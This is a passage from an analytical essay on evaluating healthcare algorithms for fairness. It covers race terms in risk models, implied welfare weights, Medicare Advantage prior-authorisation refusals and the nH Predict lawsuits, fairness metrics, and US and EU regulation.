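Race terms can also affect how regulators judge hospitals and clinics. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and for most people with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres on their patients' deaths. Suppose a centre has 20 deaths in a year. It looks average if a model with race predicts 20 deaths, but has 9% fewer than expected if a model without race predicts 22. Medicare officials stopped collecting race and ethnicity for these calculations in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a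 small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) reports an analysis finding that removing race and ethnicity could make thousands of centres appear better or worse with no change in their care. Patients may use the ratings to choose a centre, but the analysis doesn't show that the change has yet led any to choose a different one.

### Can a race term make up for worse data?

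The strongest recent argument for keeping some race terms is based on data quality rather than biology. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson argued in 2024 that a race term can correct for records that are less complete in one group. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but in their data it was less informative for Black participants, probably because it was recorded less reliably. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race put more of them in the high-risk group, which could get them more screening.

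In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people, 20 of whom have a family history of a cancer. Those 20 have a 10% risk of the cancer, and everyone else has a 2% risk. The records show all 20 family histories in group A but only 5 in group B. Doctors screen anyone whose predicted risk is at least 3%.

| People with no recorded family history | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 80 | 95 |
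| Actual average risk | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Predicted risk, model without group | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Predicted risk, model with group | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The model with group membership screens all 95 people in B, including 15 whose true risk is 10%. The model without it screens nobody in the table, so it misses those 15.

It also screens 80 people in B who have a risk of only 2%. If a nurse asked all 95 about their relatives, the doctors could find the 15 and avoid screening the other 80. The main reply to the argument is therefore that a race term can correct a group's average but can't identify which members have the missing family history. This reply is less convincing when nobody can recover that history, for example because a patient's parents died without a diagnosis. Improving records also takes time, and a hospital has to decide whom to screen in the meantime.

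The history of the kidney equations supports looking for a better measurement. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the old race term because, with the 2009 equation, the same estimate corresponded to essentially the same directly measured kidney function in Black and other patients, but with the 2021 equation it doesn't. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit*, however, reports that the new equation is more accurate in both groups. Zelnick and colleagues found that the common estimates didn't match measured function well among Black adults with kidney disease, so even an equation that was right on average would give many patients the wrong number.

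Creatinine is part of the problem, because its level depends on muscle as well as the kidneys. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gives doctors a second measurement. According to Obayemi and colleagues, the race adjustment was 16% in an equation that used creatinine alone and 8% in one that used both substances.

As in the earlier care programme example, a race term also inherits any bias in the label, so a developer needs to know that the recorded outcomes are more reliable than the inputs. Even then, the correction is an average from one set of records. If a clinic that already takes careful family histories from its Black patients used a term fitted elsewhere, it would overestimate the risk of those with no family history. The racial categories can also be a poor fit. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 22% to 43% of respondents, depending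 on the algorithm, did not see themselves in the categories it offered.

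## How can an evaluation take account of who holds power?

Some people can choose an algorithm's objective, control its data, reverse its decisions or stop a hospital from using it, while others are affected by its results, including its mistakes, and have none of these powers. An impact-based evaluation can measure the results very well and still leave out this difference in power.

Suppose a hospital runs a trial of two scores for filling the 200 places in a care programme. The trial can show which score prevents more admissions, and in which groups. It can't show why there are 200 places instead of 400, who decided that the programme should aim to prevent admissions, or whether patients who miss out can ask anyone to reconsider. These things are the same in both arms, so comparing the arms can't reveal their effects. But they still matter to patients. If managers can change the objective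 next year without telling anyone, patients can't count on the benefits the trial found.

Kasy and Abebe ask who controls the data about people and who picks the algorithm and its objective, an issue they call "ownership of the means of prediction". An evaluator who accepts the owner's objective can miss a serious problem. Kasy imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees it expects to be most profitable, and so passes over people who are likely to have children or to care for older relatives. An economist who examines the algorithm finds no bias, because it is maximising profit as the company intended.

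### What weights would justify a decision?

An evaluator using a welfare function first decides how much a gain to each person should count, which is that person's welfare weight, and then looks for the rule that does the most good. Kasy and Abebe also work in reverse, starting with the rule a decision-maker actually uses and finding the welfare weights that would make it the best rule. They propose these *implied welfare weights* as one measure of people's social power.

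Let $c$ be the cost of treating one person, $b(x)$ the expected benefit for people with record $x$, and $\omega(x)$ the value in dollars that the decision-maker places on one unit of benefit to them. If $w(x)$ is their chance of treatment, the decision-maker wants to make this average as large as possible:

$$E[\,w(X)\,(\omega(X)\,b(X) - c)\,]$$

Each kind of patient adds a separate term, so the decision-maker can consider them one at a time. Treating people with record $x$ raises the total if $\omega(x)\,b(x)$ is greater than $c$ and lowers it if $\omega(x)\,b(x)$ is smaller. When the benefit is positive, we can divide by it:

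$$\text{treated: } \omega(x) \ge \frac{c}{b(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{refused: } \omega(x) \le \frac{c}{b(x)}$$

If the decision-maker draws lots among people with the same record, the two sides must be equal, because otherwise treating all of them or none of them would be better.

Suppose a programme costs $5,000 per patient. The hospital enrols a woman who would gain 0.10 quality-adjusted life years, so it must value a year of healthy life for her at $50,000 or more. It refuses a man who would gain 0.25, so it must value a year of healthy life for him at $20,000 or less. The hospital therefore values her health at least two and a half times as much as his.

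That ratio holds even if $5,000 is the wrong figure. When places are scarce, the right figure is the benefit that the next person in line loses by not getting a place. That benefit may be hard to estimate, but it is the same for both patients, so it cancels when we divide one bound by the other.

The bounds can be wide, since a weight of $5 million would also explain why the hospital enrolled the first patient. More decisions narrow them. If the hospital refuses someone from her group who would gain only 0.08, and we assume that everyone in the group has the same weight, that weight is between $50,000 and $62,500.

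### Is a low weight really a lack of power?

The hospital might value both patients equally and have refused the second for another reason.

| Why the hospital refused him | What the refusal implies about his weight |
|---|---|
| It wrongly thought he would gain only 0.05 | At most $100,000 |
| His record looks like those of people who gain 0.08 on average | At most $62,500 |
| He needs home visits, which raise his cost to $15,000 | At most $60,000 |
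| The law limits the programme to people over 65, and he is 60 | Nothing |

In every row, a weight of $55,000 for each patient would explain both decisions. Kasy and Abebe's formula treats the expected benefit as known, so it attributes any mistake about the benefit to the decision-maker's values.

An evaluator could try to tell a misjudged benefit from a low weight by showing the hospital the better estimates. If the hospital then enrols the second patient, it had probably misjudged his benefit. If it still refuses him, and neither cost nor law explains why, a low weight is the more likely explanation. After researchers showed the manufacturer of the care programme algorithm the problem with ranking patients by cost, it helped to test a new label, which is some evidence of a mistake rather than indifference. But a mistake can also reflect a group's lack of power. A hospital may not know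 how much the group would benefit because nobody with influence has asked it to find out.

A high weight on someone's health doesn't prove that they have power. Hospitals spend a great deal on newborn babies, who have no say in how the money is spent. The weights can show whose health a rule favours, but an evaluator has to find out separately who made the rule.

Kasy and Abebe didn't calculate implied weights in their COMPAS study, but they mention related work by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues on inferring policymakers' values from their policies.

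### Studying the whole organisation

Narayanan wrote his essay on algorithmic fairness in 2025 for a collection published in 2026. The "category error" in its title is treating fairness as a property of a model rather than of the whole organisation that makes the decisions.

One of his examples comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when judges began using risk scores to set bail. The scores were no more biased than the judges, and within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. But releases rose more in mostly white rural counties than in more racially mixed urban ones because judges responded differently to the scores, so testing the scores alone could not have revealed the disparity.

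Narayanan also argues that comparing groups is too narrow a test. If COMPAS had made the same mistakes for Black and white defendants, people could still have objected to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. In one test, a tool that rates applicants on video gave a much higher score when someone digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. Employers use such tools mainly for low-paid jobs, so the burden falls mostly on people with lower incomes, and an auditor who compares groups of applicants within one tool won't see that.

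Being unable to appeal a decision can do more harm than a difference in error rates. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data and with no opportunity to appeal. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Narayanan thinks organisations resist appeals because handling them takes staff, and they automated largely to save on staff. He describes a pattern in which companies sell a tool as fully automatic and then, when it makes mistakes, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

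Narayanan's criticism of how objectives are chosen applies directly to medicine. As the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959, officials have usually discovered what they value by choosing between actual policies, but an algorithm needs its objective in advance. The most persistent party may then set that objective, or engineers may choose whatever is easiest to compute. In organ allocation, Narayanan says, algorithms have put saving the most lives or years of life ahead of other ideas about who deserves an organ, with little public debate. He wants a process that produces explicit goals, reflects a compromise between the people affected, and lets the public see what was decided.

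Findings of discrimination have nevertheless forced corrections. Narayanan himself lists several: Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon abandoned software that rated women's CVs unfairly, and British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure, but says such cases are few. A much larger correction came in medicine, where more than 21,000 transplant candidates got waiting time back after years of criticism of race-based kidney equations.

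The kidney case weakens, at least for medicine, his claim that the fairness movement has achieved little. But it supports his view that institutions matter, because one national body could order every transplant centre to act. A finding of unfairness is less likely to lead to a correction when the organisation responsible for correcting the mistake profits from it.

### When an insurer decides that care should end

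Many older Americans get Medicare through private *Medicare Advantage* plans, which the government pays. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve care before paying for it. They have been especially reluctant to approve post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay.

In October 2024, majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the three largest insurers they had examined. The report found that in 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for post-acute care about three times as often as requests overall, and Humana more than 16 times as often. UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022 (report figures quoted in a document published by the North Dakota Legislature, 2025). Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage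 plans* (2024) reports that the company was automating its process during those years.

Later reports by the US health department's inspector general were consistent with these findings, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. A Democratic and a Republican senator then demanded records from the same three companies, Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office announced.

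Much of the controversy concerns an algorithm called nH Predict, made by naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the algorithm compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care she will need. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

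The rise in refusals came after UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, but that doesn't show that the algorithm caused it. The Senate figures cover requests to start any kind of post-acute care, while the lawsuit is about ending payment for care that had already begun. UnitedHealth has also shown the court that it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. To estimate the algorithm's effect, an evaluator would need the numbers of refusals and terminations for nursing facilities alone, before and after 2019, and the same numbers from a similar insurer that didn't use the algorithm.

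### What do appeals reveal?

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

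| Refusals in 2024 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 3.6 million |
| Appealed and reversed, at least in part | 380,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 90,000 |

Insurers reversed about 81% of the refusals that people appealed. This is another case of selective labels, because we don't know what would have happened to the other refusals on appeal. The share of all refusals that insurers would have reversed could be anywhere from 9%, if they upheld all the others, to 98%, if they reversed all the others. People probably appeal when they have a good chance of winning, in which case the true figure is below 81%.

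An insurer's decision to reverse a refusal to pay for care doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. KFF points out that an insurer may give in to avoid an independent review, because losing one can hurt the plan's quality rating. The insurer might then pay for care it still considers unnecessary.

Refusal rates can also mislead. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), from an organisation of American internists, quotes KFF's figures for individual insurers. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests for approval and Elevance refused 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received about one request per member and Elevance about three, so both issued roughly 13 refusals per 100 members. An insurer can lower its refusal rate by requiring approval for routine care that it nearly always accepts.

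Newer figures have the same weakness. Insurers had to post their 2025 results by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that these insurers reversed 67% of appealed decisions, compared with 47% for insurers that manage Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. These figures come from a different source and cover different requests from the 2024 ones, so we can't conclude that refusals rose or that reversals fell. They also combine all medical services and all patients, so they don't show post-acute care separately or whether some groups of patients appeal less than others.

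Appeals determine who pays for an insurer's mistakes. If refusing a stay saves the insurer $S$, patients appeal a share $a$ of refusals, and the insurer reverses a share $r$ of those, it keeps on average

$$S\,(1 - a\,r)$$

An insurer that approves unnecessary care loses money, but one that refuses necessary care usually doesn't unless the patient appeals. Based on the 2024 figures, insurers keep about 91% of the savings from refusals, assuming expensive and cheap refusals are equally likely to be reversed and ignoring the cost of handling appeals.

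Implied welfare weights come closest to measuring power here. Suppose two patients would each gain 0.05 healthy years from rehabilitation that costs $5,000. The insurer refuses to pay for either, then pays for one after she appeals. Its final decisions imply a weight of at least $100,000 per healthy year for her and at most $100,000 for the other patient. If the appeal gave the insurer no new medical information, the weights differ because only one patient appealed.

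### What have the lawsuits established?

Patients or their families have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna. The table compares their main allegations with other evidence.

| Allegation | What else is known |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth and Humana used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement | Both companies deny it, and no court has decided |
| The insurers reversed about 90% of refusals that patients appealed | Across all Medicare Advantage plans and services, the figure was 81% in 2024 |
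| Only about 0.2% of patients appealed | Across all plans and services, patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024 |
| Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second | The case is still in progress |

The second allegation is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". As Potter explains, 90% is the share of refusals that were reversed when patients challenged them. If both of the complaint's figures are right, insurers reversed about 0.18% of all refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* reports the same two figures from the complaint against Humana. The complaints' 0.2% and KFF's 11.5% may differ because the complaints count policyholders and KFF counts refused requests, so neither figure can confirm or refute the other.

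Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that made the cost-based care programme algorithm, says that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan care. A spokesperson told Becker's that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Humana says that physicians decide and that it didn't use the tool to refuse coverage (*Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan*, 2025).

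The formal rule may matter less than the pressure on staff. A doctor could sign every decision and still have little freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Potter cites news reporting on internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, though a target like this may apply to an average over many patients.

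In the UnitedHealth case, the judge let claims about breach of contract and good faith proceed but found that federal law ruled out several others. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs don't have to show that the algorithm was inaccurate or that it treated one group worse.

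The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth have gained access to information that patients don't normally see. An *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents about the algorithm's goals and expected benefits, the savings it projected for post-acute care, and its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care. But it can withhold the algorithm's data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn who chose the algorithm's objective and why, without being able to check its predictions.

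None of this settles whether the insurers did anything wrong. Georgetown Law's list of filings in the UnitedHealth case, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. In August 2025, the court in Kentucky let fraud and contract claims against Humana go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead*, 2025). That court's *Order* (2026) gives Humana until January 2027 to respond to the plaintiffs' request to represent all its affected members. The schedules for UnitedHealth and Cigna also run into 2027.

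### What could an evaluator record?

The insurers' cases suggest several things that an evaluator could record alongside patients' outcomes.

| Question | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | Who approved it, what savings they expected, and what patients changed | Patients may sit on a committee that has no influence |
| Who controls the data? | Whether patients and outside researchers can see the data and rules | Access is of little use to someone who can't analyse them |
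| Who can challenge a decision? | Shares of refusals appealed and reversed, by group | Insurers may reverse sound decisions to avoid a review |
| Can staff disagree? | How often they override the algorithm, and any targets or penalties | Staff may rarely override it because it is usually right |
| Who can stop it? | Which body has the authority, and whether it has used it | A board may have authority on paper that it would never use |

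Appeals need to be broken down by group because equal reversal rates can hide a large difference. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests in each of two groups, and half the refusals in each group are wrong. People in group B appeal less, perhaps because fewer of them have a relative with time to deal with the paperwork. If the same share of appeals succeeds in both groups, the insurer corrects fewer of its wrong refusals in group B.

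| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Refusals reversed | 160 | 40 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 340 | 460 |

The last row assumes that the insurer reverses only wrong refusals. The refusals are equally accurate in both groups, but 120 more people in group B go without care they should have had. A real insurer's records wouldn't contain the first row, but an evaluator could estimate it by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals from each group, including those that nobody appealed.

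More appeals and overrides aren't always better. Both take time, and Narayanan notes that few people have tried to measure the burden of human involvement. He also cites a study in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm when they overrode it. An evaluator should therefore count how often staff overrode a health algorithm and check what happened to those patients.

KFF's figures show that patients' objections often change individual decisions. Evidence that patients or the public can change an algorithm's objective is harder to find. In KFF's 2026 podcast *AI in Health Care*, the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities an algorithm is meant to serve should help govern it, but this is an opinion about what should happen.

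Research on bail suggests how much public input could matter. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The respondents thought even short stays in jail were so harmful that, by their standards, no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain. A court that adopted those values would have to change its threshold drastically or stop using the scores for detention. But the survey only measured what people wanted and gave them no control over what courts do.

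A health system could test whether patient participation makes a difference by recording an algorithm's objective, threshold and number of places before patients join the discussion, then comparing them with the final version. It would also need to record which of the patients' proposals it rejected and who made that decision. If several clinics were developing similar programmes, the health system could randomly choose some to work with a patient panel, then check whether their programmes differed from the others and whether their patients fared better.

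## What role is left for fairness metrics in hospitals and in law?

A hospital deciding whether to buy a prediction model can't yet measure the model's effect on its patients, but it can run the model on last year's records and compare the predictions with what happened in each group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that developers can make this kind of comparison before deployment, which lowers the chance of harm.

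Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, compared common readmission models using 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. Two of the models, LACE and HOSPITAL, are points scores that staff use to choose patients for extra help. (The researchers left two blood tests out of HOSPITAL because their data didn't include them.)

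| | Actual readmissions | Predicted by LACE | Predicted by HOSPITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients, Maryland | 11.1% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Black patients, Maryland | 12.8% | 18.6% | 14.1% |
| White patients, Florida | 13.9% | 14.8% | 14.1% |
| Black patients, Florida | 17.1% | 21.3% | 18.3% |

LACE and HOSPITAL both overstate risk more for Black patients than for white patients, but the gap is much larger for LACE. In Maryland, LACE's predicted risk for Black patients is nearly 6 points too high, compared with just over 1 point for HOSPITAL. A hospital choosing between the two could learn this without trying either on a patient.

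The table doesn't show who would be better off. If nurses call patients with high scores, Black patients would get more calls under LACE than their recorded readmissions justify, and the extra calls might help them. The data include returns to any hospital in the state, but they miss patients who get worse at home. Wang and colleagues conclude that fairness measures are a useful routine check but can't explain a disparity or show which policy would reduce it.

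### How strong is the case for metrics?

Checking a fairness metric takes far fewer patients than measuring a model's effect on disparities. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in group A and 70% in group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an auditor needs about 290 readmitted patients from each group. If 20% of patients in A and 30% in B are readmitted, the auditor needs about 2,400 past records in total. Now suppose access to the model lowers readmissions from 20% to 18% in A and from 30% to 26% in B. A randomised trial would need about 56,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting that the gap in readmissions had narrowed.

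Fairness metrics are easy to calculate from old records only if those records include each patient's group. The Colorado child protection agency, for example, had no recorded race for 29% of children. The metrics are also imprecise for small groups.

Outcome measurement can also be slow, depending on the outcome. A hospital knows within a month whether a patient has been readmitted, but it may take years to see whether screening has saved anyone's sight. Outcomes also mix the algorithm's effect with other influences, but this is mainly a problem for simple before-and-after comparisons, since randomisation can separate the two.

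Metrics are most useful when they help locate a fault. Barocas and colleagues describe a study of speech recognition in which Black and white people spoke the same words. Error rates were higher for Black speakers, and because the words were identical, the fault was probably in the part of the system that processes sound rather than the part that predicts which words go together. A trial of the whole system might show that it served Black users worse without showing which part to repair.

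THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction* gives the example of genetic tools for choosing the dose of a blood thinner. Some of these tools worked well for people of European ancestry but left out important variants that are common among African Americans. A developer can find this fault and begin to correct it without knowing how each clinic will use the tool. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* similarly looks for bias in a model's individual inputs, using Dutch health records.

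Testing only one component of a system can miss failures at an earlier stage. Barocas and colleagues note that a face-identification system can't recognise a face that the detection software has missed, so testing it only on detected faces hides those errors. The same can happen if a sepsis model gives no score until a patient's blood results arrive. Suppose that, of 100 patients with sepsis in each group, 95 in A and 70 in B get a score in time, and the model flags 80% of those with scores. An audit of only these patients would find equal sensitivity, even though the model flagged 76 of the 100 patients in A and 56 of the 100 in B.

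Fairness metrics are also useful to a developer that sells the same model to many hospitals. The developer can't know whether a clinic will use a score that predicts missed appointments to double-book patients or to offer them lifts. It therefore can't promise a particular effect on health, but it chooses the label and the inputs and can answer for those. Its test results may not hold at every hospital. Wang and colleagues found that racial differences in error rates varied between hospitals and with the share of Black patients a hospital served, so each buyer needs a test on its own records.

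### Which metrics are worth calculating?

A 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which France's Institut national du cancer (2026) summarises, found only 19 fairness metrics that researchers had developed explicitly for health care, including just one for clinical use. It also found that they relied too heavily on metrics that depend on a threshold. If a hospital short of nurses raises its threshold from 20% to 30%, for example, the sensitivity in the vendor's brochure no longer applies.

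A hospital can choose a fairness metric to match the decision when the labels are trustworthy and it knows how it will use the score.

| Decision | Metric to compare between groups | What a gap might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone above a guideline's threshold | Actual risk among people who score close to the threshold | Doctors are treating one group at a lower risk than the other |
| Refer patients when software finds a tumour on a scan, with biopsies to confirm | Sensitivity and false positive rate | The software had too few examples from one group, or its tumours are harder to see |
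| Give limited places to the sickest patients | Directly measured illness among people just above the cut-off | The label understates one group's need |
| Act on an automatic score | Share of patients who get a score in time | Missing data are excluding people |

Calibration has already been useful in practice. Chakradeo and colleagues cite Dutch research in which SCORE2, the European heart-risk formula, performed less well for people with low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. The researchers recommended that doctors also use their own judgement when assessing these patients. That is a sensible precaution, but a corrected formula would be better, because a doctor who knows only that a score is unreliable may adjust it by too much or too little.

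According to GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026), an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* argues that hospitals must address biased training data and how they use models. The evidence supports this, but hospitals should still check fairness metrics. A hospital that had compared how ill patients from different groups were at the same score would have found the fault in the cost-based care programme algorithm before enrolling anyone.

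### What should a hospital check and record?

Runquist addresses the leaders who decide which AI tools a health system buys. He asks them to set up governance before deployment, demand information from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. His article comes with a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race as an input. His contribution is mainly to assign each decision in existing frameworks to a particular part of a health system's leadership, and he doesn't present the result as a new framework.

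Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three people with type 2 diabetes on questions for health professionals to ask about an algorithm. The questions cover who developed it, what its goal is, which population it suits and what could go wrong. For example, Danish doctors judge a baby's growth in the womb against Scandinavian data, so a healthy baby from an ethnic group with naturally smaller babies may seem too small. This can lead to unnecessary tests and worry for the parents. The researchers also discuss a score for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, that clinicians developed without patients. Clinicians often overlook fatigue, which people whose disease counts as mild often have and which matters a great deal to them.

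After launch, the hospital can count how many people from each group reach each step between the score and the outcome. The table shows invented counts for the nurse's calls, for a model with equal error rates in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Left hospital | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Got a score | 980 | 900 |
| Flagged | 314 | 342 |
| Nurse rang | 283 | 308 |
| Patient answered | 226 | 154 |

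Group B loses patients at two steps, the scoring and the phone call. About 14 more patients in B would speak to the nurse if they were as likely to get a score as patients in A, and about 92 more would if they were as likely to answer the phone. The hospital should therefore work on the unanswered calls first, by calling at different times or texting before it calls, and leave the missing scores until later. Neither count shows whether the calls prevent readmissions.

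Some health systems, such as Duke Health in North Carolina, have programmes for evaluating and governing AI. Duke Health's *Guest Editorial* describes how bias can enter through data, workflows, implementation decisions and the way staff use a tool. The programme's staff recommend checks from development through to continuous monitoring. Studies of individual steps provide more useful evidence about what monitoring finds than these recommendations do.

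*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, the earlier study of alerts in primary care, notes that Black patients with high blood pressure are more likely than others to have it uncontrolled. Yet Black patients in the study were no less likely than white patients to receive alerts and have clinicians act on them. A hospital that tracked only alerts and responses would have missed that gap in health. Penn's reminder programme went further by tracking whether patients completed their appointments, but that still measures care, not health.

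### Who should be able to stop the tool?

*Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* points out that a team has to decide who has the authority to act and how it will monitor fairness. Otherwise, an analyst may find a problem that nobody is responsible for fixing.

Relying on the clinician who sees each score isn't enough. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises an argument in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues that human review of AI decisions offers more symbolic reassurance than real protection. Two of their reasons are that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning a system's output properly, and that a single reviewer can miss harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. A doctor who sees four flagged patients a week is unlikely to notice that the model is missing older Black women across the whole hospital,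 so somebody has to look at the combined records.

That reviewer will see many gaps due to chance. If a hospital tests ten groups every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about six false alarms a year even if nothing is wrong. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known comparisons of this kind exploratory, because it is hard to account for everything else that affects performance. A hospital can reduce needless stoppages by deciding in advance which findings call for an investigation and which call for an immediate stop.

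| Finding | Possible response |
|---|---|
| At the threshold, one group's actual risk is far from its predicted risk | Stop using the score for that decision until someone has checked the labels and recalibrated the model |
| Staff rarely contact flagged patients in one group | Keep the score and correct how staff offer help |
| One group's health is worse than it would be under the comparator | Stop, and look for other explanations before restarting |
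| Both groups benefit but the gap widens | Change the outreach or how the hospital allocates places |
| The group is too small to tell | Combine data with other hospitals and set a date to decide |

Turning off an algorithm also affects patients. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in child welfare investigations was wider before staff had the algorithm, so turning it off could widen the gap again. Before a hospital stops using a tool, it should know what staff will do instead and which patients that would affect.

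### What does American law require?

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term includes software and paper flowcharts for triage, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. It would therefore cover the kidney and lung equations as well as machine learning.

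The rule bans discrimination through these tools. It also requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses that take race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk that they lead to discrimination. The general ban would cover a tool that ranked patients only by past spending, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for it. The rule doesn't name a fairness metric or require hospitals to measure patients' outcomes by group.

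Hospitals had to comply with these duties by 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026) notice, which confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The effect of these duties depends largely on enforcement. The American College of Radiology reported before the deadline that changing priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance had made the government's intentions less clear.

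A second set of federal rules covers what software developers tell hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

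ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 that removes these requirements. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*) but removed 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule is much narrower than the proposal, but it still removes the "model cards" describing AI tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

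Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation* says ONC justified the change partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. This concern is reasonable because a description of a model helps patients only if somebody reads it and acts on it. But the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed removing it, which left little time for evidence to build up.

Under these rules, a hospital must still look for tools that could discriminate, but federal certification will no longer require developers to supply the information that would help find them.

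### How does the European Union's AI Act compare?

*Ethical Considerations in Health Technology Assessment for Precision Medicine*, a Greek study of expert opinion, notes that the EU's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk and requires transparency, human oversight and monitoring after a product goes on sale. The Act also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination and, where appropriate, to state in their instructions how well a system performs for particular groups. It therefore comes closer to requiring model-level metrics than the American nondiscrimination rule does.

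The Act's 2024 text applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. For systems that triage emergency patients, it proposed moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027. On either timetable, a hospital buying an AI medical device in late 2026 can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk duties to get performance figures by group.

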